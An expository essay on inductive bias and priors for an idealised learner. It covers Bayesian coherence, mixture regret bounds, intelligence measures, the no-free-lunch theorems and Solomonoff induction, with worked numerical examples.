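# Inductive biases and priors for a hyper-rational learner

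## What would make a learner hyper-rational?

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. Every learner has one, because data alone never determine what lies beyond them. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, gives an example. For a couple of days, someone logs how energetic they feel, then joins the points with straight lines and extends the outermost lines to cover all other days. The resulting curve is a fair approximation near the logged points, but far from them it rises or falls for ever, although real energy goes up and down. More logging will not help, because the method cannot produce a curve that keeps fluctuating outside the data.

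When a learner works with probabilities, its inductive bias is a prior, which is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing the data. A statistician may write a prior down, but in a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, the prior is only implicit in the design and training. Some priors work far better than others. The most ambitious question is which priors would let an artificial learner learn nearly everything it could from the evidence on almost any subject.

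"Hyper-rational" is a convenient name for such a learner, though the word has no standard technical meaning and its existing uses mean something different. Elster (2015), in *Rationality and behavior*, uses "hyperrationality" for the failing of people who search for the best decision in the abstract and ignore the cost of the search. For example, tourists in the south of France drive to Spain for cheap cigarettes "as if gasoline were free". In game theory, Eshaghi Gordji and Askari (2018), in *Hyper-rational choice theory*, use the term for a player who considers other players' profit or loss as well as their own. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no unified definition of even a rational agent in AI research.

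In the sense that matters for inductive bias, a hyper-rational learner is one that comes close to the best possible use of evidence and computing power across a very wide range of domains. That comes down to three demands:

1. The learner's beliefs and choices are coherent, meaning consistent with one another, whatever their accuracy.
2. Its prior gives real weight to what turns out to be true.
3. It spends its computing power well.

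A learner can meet any of these and fail the others. For example, a perfectly consistent learner can be wrong for a very long time, and a learner with a very good prior can need longer than the age of the universe to compute what that prior implies about tomorrow.

### Coherent beliefs and choices

Coherent beliefs obey at least the laws of probability, which require that no probability is negative and that the probabilities of all the rival possibilities sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* shows how breaking these laws can cost money. Suppose an agent gives a claim probability 0.75 and its denial 0.30, and buys bets at matching prices. It pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one worth $100 if the claim is false. It has spent $105 and will collect $100 whether the claim is true or false. Philosophers call such a set of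 bets a Dutch book.

One objection to the Dutch book argument is that someone who hates gambling may turn down good bets without any fault in their beliefs. Another is that avoiding losses is a practical reason to follow what looks like a rule about truth. Some Bayesians therefore prefer to argue from accuracy. For any incoherent set of probabilities, another set is closer to the truth whatever happens.

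Coherence also governs how beliefs change. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis H once data D have come in:

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, and P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the average of P(D | H) over all the learner's hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Updating raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the data better than this average and lowers the probability of those that predicted it worse. With only two hypotheses, it is easier to work in odds because P(D) cancels. The new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the two values of P(D | H).

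The usual standard for choices is expected utility. The agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, for how good the outcome is. For each available action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and wins a dollar for a right guess. With fair coins, one head has probability 1/2, while no heads and two heads have probability 1/4 each, so guessing "one" is worth 50 cents and either other guess is worth 25 cents. If the player instead believes that each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads has probability 0.81 and "two" becomes the best guess. Because the calculation uses the agent's beliefs, an agent that maximises expected utility flawlessly still picks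 poor actions if its beliefs are poor.

Bayes' rule doesn't specify a learner's starting beliefs, or prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if an observer sees a hundred ravens, all black, whether they should become more confident that the next raven will be black depends on their prior. Confidence rises under some coherent priors and stays the same or falls under others. Subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add further rules, such as spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to, and these rules have long been controversial.

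### The price of a low prior

We can calculate how much a poor prior worsens a learner's predictions. Log loss scores a prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the prediction gave the outcome probability 1, the loss is zero; for 1/2 it is one bit, for 1/4 two bits, and for 0 it is infinite. Losses on successive observations add up because the probabilities multiply. A predictor's regret relative to a rival is its total loss minus the rival's.

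Now take a learner with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives some probability to every possible sequence x of observations. The learner predicts with their weighted average, a Bayesian mixture, in which the weights w are the prior probabilities:

M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + w₃P₃(x) + …

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, need only one line to show how well this does. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term: M(x) ≥ wᵢPᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

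−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ Pᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ)

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the right side is the loss of hypothesis i plus a fixed amount. So a mixture loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than a hypothesis to which it gave prior weight w. Much of the theory of ideal learning depends on this bound.

The bound holds for every sequence, even one an adversary picks, and does not grow with the sequence's length. It does not require any hypothesis on the list to be true. But it only limits how much worse the mixture predicts than the hypotheses on the list, so if they all predict badly, the mixture may too. It also does not cover a hypothesis with weight zero, because no evidence can raise that weight.

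A small example illustrates the bound. Two learners, A and B, watch the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Both consider only two hypotheses. "Alternating from 0" gives each observed bit probability 1, and "fair coin" gives it 1/2, so every bit doubles the odds in favour of the pattern. Learner A starts with probability 1/4 for the pattern, or odds of 1 to 3. The odds are 2 to 3 after one bit and 4 to 3 after two. Learner B starts with probability 2^-20, about one in a million, and needs twenty bits to reach about even odds.

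| Bits seen | A: probability of the pattern | A: total loss in bits | B: probability of the pattern | B: total loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 2 | 57% | 1.2 | 0.0004% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 2.0 | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 2.0 | just over 50% | 19.0 |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 2.0 | 99.9% | 20.0 |

The alternating hypothesis has zero loss, so each learner's regret equals its loss, which approaches the upper bound of log₂(4) = 2 bits for A and log₂(2^20) = 20 bits for B. Coherence alone does not make a learner effective. Both learners follow Bayes' rule exactly, and no bookmaker could sell either of them a set of bets that guarantees a loss, yet B predicts little better than a coin toss for most of the first twenty bits of a simple alternating sequence.

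How much this matters depends on how much data there is. Eighteen extra bits of loss are negligible over a million observations but very large over fifteen. A hypothesis therefore has "real weight" if log₂(1/w), where w is its prior weight, is small compared with the evidence the learner is going to get. A learner can't give high weight to every hypothesis, because the weights sum to at most 1, so at most four hypotheses can have a weight of 1/4 each. A learner with no preferences can't generalise either. The best-known compromise is the universal prior, which gives some weight to every computer program and more to the shorter ones.

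### Computing power well spent

The mixture also requires computation that is not included in the bound. To predict the next bit exactly, the learner has to compute the prediction of every hypothesis on its list.

Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that no perfectly rational agent can exist outside trivial environments. Such an agent would maximise expected utility at every instant, but choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually reach the answer that would have been right when it began to think. A chess program that meets this standard finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. Another standard requires the agent to choose the best course of deliberation first, but that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

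Russell and Subramanian settle on bounded optimality, which an agent achieves if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. This standard compares programs, which a designer can choose, rather than actions, some of which no program could find in time. A hyper-rational learner would meet it, unlike Elster's tourists. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies a related idea to current AI agents, which must continually choose how much computation, money and human attention to spend on making decisions.

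These demands conflict. Ebtekar and colleagues note that adding many more rivals to a mixture protects the learner against each of them but drastically increases computing time. A learner's sample efficiency, meaning how little data it needs to reach a given level of performance, therefore depends partly on how much computation it can use.

### Two measures of general effectiveness

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn the phrase into a formula:

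Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the total reward agent π can expect in μ. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed computer, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it earns high reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else. A crude agent that only keeps a table of which actions brought which rewards scores higher because it exploits simple regularities in almost every environment. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses these weights as its prior over computable environments and plans over all possible futures. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly.

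Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from a complaint about tests of skill: a developer can buy any amount of skill at a known task with built-in knowledge or with training data. What should count is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over a chosen scope of tasks, weighted by their value. "Priors" here is the share of the task's shortest solution that the system already contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the starting system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. Chollet illustrates the last idea with labelled points on a line. Given "false" at −0.75 and "true"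 at 0.15, one of the shortest rules that fit is "true above zero", and it fails when −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that stores the points and copies the nearest one gets it right.

Legg and Hutter's measure counts reward regardless of where the ability came from, so an agent that starts with the right knowledge can score as well as one that learns fast. Chollet's measure adjusts for that knowledge. Legg and Hutter also want one absolute scale for all agents, while Chollet holds that a measure only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, in practice the human range, since human minds are themselves specialised. For example, people easily find nearly the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb.

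Neither formula accounts for how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter place no limits on an agent's internal workings, and Chollet leaves computing efficiency as a possible later addition. Whether either formula captures intelligence itself is also disputed. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker doubts that the intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, though efficient skill acquisition is surely a manifestation of it.

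A hyper-rational learner needs something like Legg and Hutter's breadth, together with the ability to learn from little evidence that Chollet emphasises. Such a learner depends on a good prior, which Chollet's measure would mostly not penalise. Chollet would control for knowledge of particular things, such as objects and numbers, but he treats assumptions about how to learn as part of intelligence, while granting that the line between the two is subjective. A bias that helps in almost every domain is mostly an assumption about how to learn.

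### How current models learn

The most general artificial learners in use are large language models, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, a network reads a very large body of text and adjusts its weights to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, with log loss as the score. The resulting model continues a text but does not answer its user, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, so developers train it further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. The last stage is often reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that earns rewards more likely. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program can check the answer to every task at this stage, so the developers don't need a separate judging model, which would make errors of its own. Developers have also made large gains by letting models use more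 computing power on intermediate steps before they answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A trained model can also adapt to examples in its input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) includes learning a new language from the input alone as one form of it. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that a model's error in such learning consists of its distance from the best Bayesian predictor and an uncertainty about the task that no model can avoid, which shrinks as the input grows longer.

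## Can one inductive bias work in every domain?

If "every domain" means every logically possible problem, no inductive bias works in all of them. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems. The computer scientists Wolpert and Schaffer published the best-known versions in the 1990s, and researchers have often cited them as proof that each domain needs its own learner. Whether that follows depends on how closely the problems that learners meet in practice resemble a random draw from all possible problems.

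### The theorem

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a simple version by counting. A learner sees a function's correct outputs for m of its n possible inputs and has to predict the output for another. Each of the n − m unseen inputs could have any of k outputs, so k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. Whichever output the learner predicts, k^(n−m−1) of these functions have it at that input, because the other n − m − 1 unseen inputs can still have any output. Every possible prediction is therefore right for one in k of the functions that fit.

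For example, let the inputs and outputs be the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner observes that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to say what it does to 0. Sixteen inputs are unseen, so 19^16 functions fit, about 288 quintillion. They split evenly over the 19 possible values at 0, with 19^15, or about 15 quintillion, for each. Most people would guess 0, because f(x) = x fits. But so does

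f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9,

if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 19, and this function maps 0 to 9.

Statistical learning theory guarantees that a learner choosing from a small family of functions will probably do about as well on new data as on its training data, but it doesn't identify which small family contains a good approximation to the truth. The straight line belongs to a small family, with only 361 functions of the form ax + b here, against 130,321 cubics. But the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b also has 361 members, including the rival function, so family size doesn't favor the line. Whether the truth is the straight line or the rival cubic, the learner whose family contains it does well and the other does badly.

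When all functions are weighted equally, every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen inputs. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. Across the eight histories, a rule that predicts today will be like yesterday therefore has the same error counts as a rule that predicts the opposite.

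### Why experience does not help

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count defeats the usual defence of an inductive bias, that it worked on past problems and so will probably work on the next one. Suppose a learner faces a series of problems, each a function, and has seen every past function in full. If we number the k^n possible functions, the series is itself a function from each problem's position to the number of the function found there, so the theorem applies to it unchanged. Even if the learner has met a thousand problems on 19 points and found f(x) = x every time, the cubic comes next in exactly as many of the possible continuations as the straight line does.

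Evolution also relied on an inductive bias, even though it produced good learners from organisms that knew almost nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues test this with a toy model in which each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function on the 19 points. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures that map it to itself survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 gets through a new input on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection here does the same thing as Bayes' rule, with the first population as the prior. Real evolution started from a better prior because, even before selection began, molecules formed simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones.

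Wolpert (2021) argues in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that the non-uniform distribution of real problems does not by itself favour any learner. Two learners, A and B, tie when their performance is averaged over all problems, and they also tie when it is averaged over all probability distributions on problems. If A beats B under some distributions, it does correspondingly worse under the others. To favour A, one has to argue for a particular kind of non-uniformity.

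Sterkenburg and Grünwald think uniform averages deserve less weight in this debate. A uniform distribution over functions amounts to assuming that unseen outputs are coin tosses, which would make learning impossible. Averaging uniformly over distributions instead of functions still requires an unexplained assumption. Wolpert replies that he uses the average as a mathematical tool, not as a belief about the universe.

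A weaker theorem avoids this dispute because it doesn't use an average. For any rule that makes predictions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. In a textbook version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, the learner sees at most half of the possible inputs. For every learner, there is a problem on which its expected error exceeds 1/4 and another learner makes no errors.

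Limiting the world to sequences that a computer can generate does not remove the difficulty either. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor then has a log loss of at least one bit at every step. Yet a program only slightly longer than the predictor's own code can generate the sequence. So every learner that we could run fails on some perfectly regular sequence.

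None of this contradicts the regret bound for Bayesian mixtures, which only compares the mixture with the hypotheses on its list. Wolpert accepts guarantees of this general kind, which compare a combined strategy with the strategies it combines, as free lunches. But he doubts that they justify much actual science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them.

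### The case for one bias across real problems

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, replaced the uniform distribution with the universal prior, which favours problems with short descriptions. Under this prior, some learner does better than chance on average at sorting unseen items into two classes. The function that labels everything "1" has at least some fixed positive probability however many items there are, so after seeing only 1s, a learner does better by answering "1" than by guessing. They call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

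Their more useful result is about a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its data. Suppose there are n items, the learner sees the labels of a small, randomly chosen share θ of them, and the true function takes K bits to describe once the items are given. For large n and simple items, the share of mistakes on the rest is then at most roughly

2K / (θn).

With a million items, a tenth of them labelled, and a function of 500 bits, that is about 1%, ignoring some constants. It matters that the training data is chosen at random. Take the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, labelled by their first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight concludes that the label is always 0 and gets the other eight wrong. No computer can run this learner exactly, because it would have to find shortest descriptions.

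These results assume that simple problems are more common. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) try to show that real data fit this assumption. Almost all possible data are incompressible because there are so few short programs. At most one string in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. A uniform average over all datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Goldblum and colleagues use similar reasoning to prove a no-free-lunch theorem, which says that a classifier with a short description will almost never predict a large set of random labels well. If it did, the classifier plus a list of corrections would be a short description of the labels, and random labels almost never have one.

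Real datasets are far from uniformly random. An ordinary compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program needed to unpack it. After random shuffling, the same data took 837 megabytes. If the reviews had been drawn uniformly at random, the chance of compressing them to 393 megabytes would have been below 1 in 10^1,292,913,987.

Goldblum and colleagues then asked whether a network built for one domain has a bias that suits others. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each column into one pixel of an image, and trained a small convolutional network on the results. Such networks are designed for pictures, and their structure presupposes that neighbouring pixels belong together, which is untrue of these tables. To measure how simple each trained network was, they allowed training to adjust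 only 250 to 2,000 numbers and then compressed the network. A network that takes K bits, trained on n examples, has with probability 1 − δ an expected error on new examples of at most

training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For instance, a network of 10,000 bits trained on 100,000 examples has a 99% probability of doing at most 19 percentage points worse on new data than in training. In the experiments, the bound nearly matched the measured test error, so the networks' simplicity was almost enough to explain why they generalised. The bound assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data.

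The same formula suggests that a program could choose the learner, too. If someone picks the best of 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples, the winner's error on new data should, with 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out error (the formula as printed gives 2.4). This only protects against picking a model that got lucky on the held-out examples, and doesn't ensure that any of the 100 million models is good.

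In another test, Goldblum and colleagues blended a small image network with a large one and penalized reliance on the large one. On CIFAR-10, a modest set of small photographs, the small network scored 94% and the large one 72%. On the much bigger ImageNet, the large network scored 81% and the small one 70%. The blend matched the better network on both datasets, but fell three points short of the small network on a third, CIFAR-100. So one learner can serve small and large datasets if it is flexible but biased toward simple answers.

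Goldblum and colleagues tested language models on number sequences. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, they built the sequences from short formulas that used addition, multiplication and integer division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest encoded formula that produced it. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences more probability than a much smaller version did. But GPT-3 could have learned this preference for simplicity from the large amount of text it was trained on.

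They therefore also tested an untrained version of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights. They measured the complexity of a string of 0s and 1s as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. Each model generated 100,000 strings of 100 bits.

| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniform random | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
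| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

The difference between untrained models and chance is statistically beyond doubt, but it is less than half a bit in a hundred. Nearly all of the preference for repetition in these longer strings came from training. On ten-bit strings, the untrained models favoured simple patterns more clearly and could complete them better than chance. This is evidence that the models have a bias before they see any data, though the bias is weak for long strings.

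### Does "the world is compressible" need a defence?

Goldblum and colleagues have measured how compressible real datasets are. They argue that the data people care about share structure, that neural networks favour the same structure, and that the no-free-lunch theorems should therefore "play no part" in how people build models. They concede that no mathematical proof could establish what real datasets are like in general.

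Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead ask what could justify using a learning method at all. They distinguish methods that take only data from methods that also take a model, which is a set of hypotheses or a prior that the user supplies. The theorems rule out a universal data-only method, but a method that takes a model can still have a guarantee relative to that model. For example, cross-validation selects the candidate that does best on held-out data, and it provably does well relative to the candidates it receives. No such proof exists for "anti-cross-validation", which selects the worst, even though the two perform equally well in a uniform average. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), this approach is limited in that no model has an absolute justification.

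On this view every bias is a substantive assumption, and "the world is compressible" is an unusually large one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it highly implausible that machine learning relies on any claim that general. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused David Hume of a logical error. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it does not follow that there is one assumption, such as the uniformity of nature, that they all need. A doctor and an astronomer can each defend the assumptions needed for their own data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that these defences will rest on further assumptions, so the demand for justification never quite ends.

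The two sides agree on the theorems, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald's argument does not depend on disputing the measurements. They disagree about whether the measurements justify any conclusion about the next dataset. Past datasets were compressible, but expecting the same of future ones means learning from past problems, and the theorem for series of problems leaves that step unsupported. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this objection directly against Goldblum and colleagues. The objection hardly matters to an engineer, because everyone who builds anything relies on the past in this way. But further examples of compressible datasets would not answer someone who doubts that the past is a guide at all.

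Whether something is compressible depends on the language used to describe it. In a language with a one-letter name for x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, that function is simpler than f(x) = x. Sterkenburg notes that every computable predictor favours short descriptions in some language, so a preference for simplicity does not by itself rule any of them out. When researchers find that a network's bias resembles a particular compression program, he regards this as a starting point for asking which data that bias suits.

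Ebtekar and colleagues try to do without the disputed premise that the world is compressible. They argue that no predictor we could realistically find would do much better than one that favours short programs with access to everything we already know. If the world turned out to have no patterns, that predictor would fail, but so would any alternative we could find.

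## What does a prior over all computer programs achieve?

A learner that starts from a prior over all computer programs makes only a limited total error in any environment that a program could simulate, however long it keeps learning. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964, and predicting from it by Bayes' rule is now called Solomonoff induction. But no computer can carry it out exactly, and its predictions depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Researchers therefore disagree about whether it is an ideal that real learners should approach.

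### Predictions from random programs

The construction starts with a reference machine, the computer that determines how long each program is. It reads a program, a string of bits, from one tape and writes its output on another, and it can't change a bit it has written. It must also be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other machine after reading an interpreter for that machine, which is a finite string of bits.

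Now suppose that coin flips supply the program. A particular program of ten bits comes up one time in 1,024, and a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. Almost all random programs print nothing interesting, but every finite string x has some chance of appearing. Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

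A program is minimal if removing its last bit would stop it from printing x. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program again for every string of useless bits that could be added to its end.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) reaches the same formula by treating all programs of some large length L as equally likely. Shorter programs get more weight because there are more ways to pad them to length L. A program that needs only ℓ bits can be padded in 2^(L−ℓ) ways, so its share of the 2^L possible programs is 2^(L−ℓ)/2^L = 2^−ℓ.

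To predict, the learner conditions on what it has seen. The probability that the next bit is 1 is

M(x1) / M(x),

where x1 is x followed by a 1. Programs whose output conflicts with the observations drop out, and the others keep their relative weights.

Each program is deterministic, but a mixture of them can still represent chance. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of someone who knows that a cat is behind one of two doors and a dog behind the other, and is 60% confident that the cat is behind the first. Each possibility fixes where the cat is, and the mixture gives a probability of 0.6 that it is behind the first door. Similarly, M equals, up to a constant factor, a Bayesian mixture over all the random processes that a computer can simulate. Each process μ has weight 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity.

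The probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can sum to less than 1, because some programs print x and then never print another bit. Solomonoff also described a rescaled version in which they sum to 1.

### An alternating sequence of 1,000 bits

Suppose the learner has seen 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for 1,000 bits. Program lengths depend on the machine, so the lengths below are only plausible assumptions.

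| Program | Length in bits | Weight relative to the first | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 for ever | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Print 01 five hundred times, then 1s for ever | 80 | 2^−30, about one in a billion | 1 |
| Print the bits listed here | 1,020 | 2^−970, about one in 10^292 | whatever comes next in the list |

The program that lists the bits takes 20 bits for the instruction and 1,000 for the list, so it has almost no influence on the prediction. Most of the remaining doubt about the next bit comes from programs like the second, which describe an exception briefly. Based on these programs alone, the chance that the pattern breaks at this point is about one in a billion.

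The listing program has more weight early on. After n bits, its weight is 2^−(20+n) and the loop's is 2^−50, so the two are equal after 30 bits. After 40 bits, the loop has about a thousand times the weight of the listing program. Because M(x) is always at least 2^−50, the learner's total log loss on the sequence never exceeds 50 bits. A learner that treats every bit as a coin toss loses 1,000 bits on the same data, and one more with each new bit.

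### The guarantee

The main theorem extends this to environments that involve chance. Suppose that a random process μ generates the data, and that some program can calculate μ's probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the true probability of each possible next bit and the learner's probability, square it, and add up the squares. Average this over the histories that μ could have produced, and sum over all steps. The total satisfies

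total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) × ln 2,

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The length of the sequence does not appear. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the guarantee in this form, up to a constant factor, and use two facts that together prove it. By the log(1/w) bound for mixtures, the learner's expected log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by at most K(μ) bits. And the expected squared error at each step is at most ln 2 times the expected extra log loss at that step.

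For example, if a 1,000-bit program can simulate a process, the total squared error is at most 693. Misjudging the probability of a bit by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total, 0.01 for each of the two possible outcomes. So the learner can be off by 0.1 or more at up to about 35,000 steps on average, even if it watches the process for billions of steps. The theorem doesn't limit when these errors occur, so they could all fall within the period that matters to the user.

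Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind in 1978. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter (1999) treats it as the main reason to trust Solomonoff's method when a sequence is long but has a short description. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) states that, for a deterministic sequence, the number of wrong predictions is also of the order of the sequence's complexity.

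In environments with chance, predicting with only the shortest program that fits the data does not in general converge to the right predictions, even though that program usually carries much of the weight (Hutter, 2005, *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*). This shortcut gives whole sequences probabilities extremely close to those under M, but a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and small discrepancies can make the ratio inaccurate.

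Rathmanner and Hutter also show how the universal prior allows evidence to confirm that all ravens are black. Laplace's rule of succession spreads the prior evenly over all possible rates of success, and estimates the probability of another success after s successes in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). After a million ravens, all black, the rule makes it almost certain that the next one is black. But it gives only even odds that the next million will all be black, and probability zero that every raven in an endless series will be. No single rate had any prior weight, so no evidence can confirm a rate of exactly 100%. Moving half of the prior to that rate is enough for a hundred black ravens to raise its probability to 99%, but someone has to choose which rates get extra weight. The universal prior instead gives positive weight to every rate that a program can compute, and more to simple ones such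 as 0, 1/2 and 1.

These results make the universal prior the strongest formal candidate for the prior of a hyper-rational learner. Such a learner's prior must give real weight to what turns out to be true, and the universal prior gives at least some weight to every computable possibility. If a program of k bits computes a rival prior, switching to that prior would save at most about k bits of loss in total. This is because, given that program, the machine needs only about log₂(1/w) further bits to pick out any hypothesis to which the rival gives weight w, so the universal prior gives that hypothesis a weight of roughly 2^−k × w or more. This argument ignores how much computation the learner would need.

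### A different machine, a different prior

These program lengths all depend on the reference machine. If machine A needs a 200-bit interpreter to imitate machine B, a program can be up to 200 bits longer on A than on B, and its weight up to 2^200 (about 10^60) times smaller. Using A instead of B adds at most 200 bits of total log loss, but when data are scarce, the choice of machine can determine every prediction.

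For any string, some universal machine prints it from a one-bit program. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a more general result, that a suitable choice of machine can give M any distribution over the sequences of a given length. Any finite set of predictions can therefore be described as a preference for simplicity. On a machine where "01 five hundred times, then 1s" takes only ten bits and "repeat 01 forever" still takes 50, the learner would predict a 1 after the thousandth bit at odds of about a trillion to one. If the next bit were a 0, continuing the pattern, the learner's log loss on that bit would be about 40 bits.

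Rathmanner and Hutter reply that one should use a "natural" machine, without built-in biases towards complicated strings. They suggest testing whether a machine is natural by checking that a short program can simulate it on an agreed standard machine. But they concede that no agreed standard exists, and that choosing the most natural machine as the standard would be circular.

Another reply is that the difference disappears with enough data. If the data come from a computable process, Solomonoff's predictor converges to the true probabilities whichever machine it uses. Sterkenburg points out that this settles little about any particular dataset. The probabilities that two machines assign to a given finite sequence can differ by any ratio, and for any two of these predictors there are infinite sequences on which they never come to agree.

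Averaging over reference machines still requires choosing their weights, which has the same effect as choosing a single machine. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that every such average is itself Solomonoff's prior on some single machine. The paper puts a prior over reference machines mainly to describe learning from a whole dataset instead of a single sequence. As data come in, weight moves to the machines that suit the dataset, and the average excess error per sequence falls to zero.

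### Measuring length from what is already known

Ebtekar and colleagues give up the search for a neutral machine and measure a program's length relative to all the information the learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point. Formally, the reference machine gets an extra tape, q, that programs can read. One can think of q as a copy of the World Wide Web. M^q(x) is then the probability that a random program with access to q prints something beginning with x.

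The change shortens many long programs. Specifying the text of *Hamlet* to someone with no background takes a whole book, but a one-line command is enough for someone with an internet connection, and the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who knows where to find a copy. Similarly, if q contains an interpreter for a programming language, a program only has to point to it. More data on the tape does not always help. Borges's imaginary Library of Babel contains every possible book, but directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book itself.

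Their Theorem 3 compares M^q with any rival predictor whose complete code is p. For every finite sequence x,

L(M^q, x) − L(rival, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c.

L is the total log loss, and c is a constant that depends only on the reference machine. MI^q(p : x) is the information that the rival's code adds about the data:

MI^q(p : x) = log₂( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ),

where M^(p,q) is the universal predictor with the rival's code added to its background information. If adding the code makes the observed data 1,000 times more probable, the rival can win by at most about ten bits plus c. In words, a rival can beat M^q substantially only if its code already contains information about the data that q lacks.

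The theorem follows from adding two differences in loss. A universal predictor that has the rival's code can run it, so it loses at most a constant more than the rival. Without the code, the universal predictor loses exactly MI^q(p : x) bits more than with the code.

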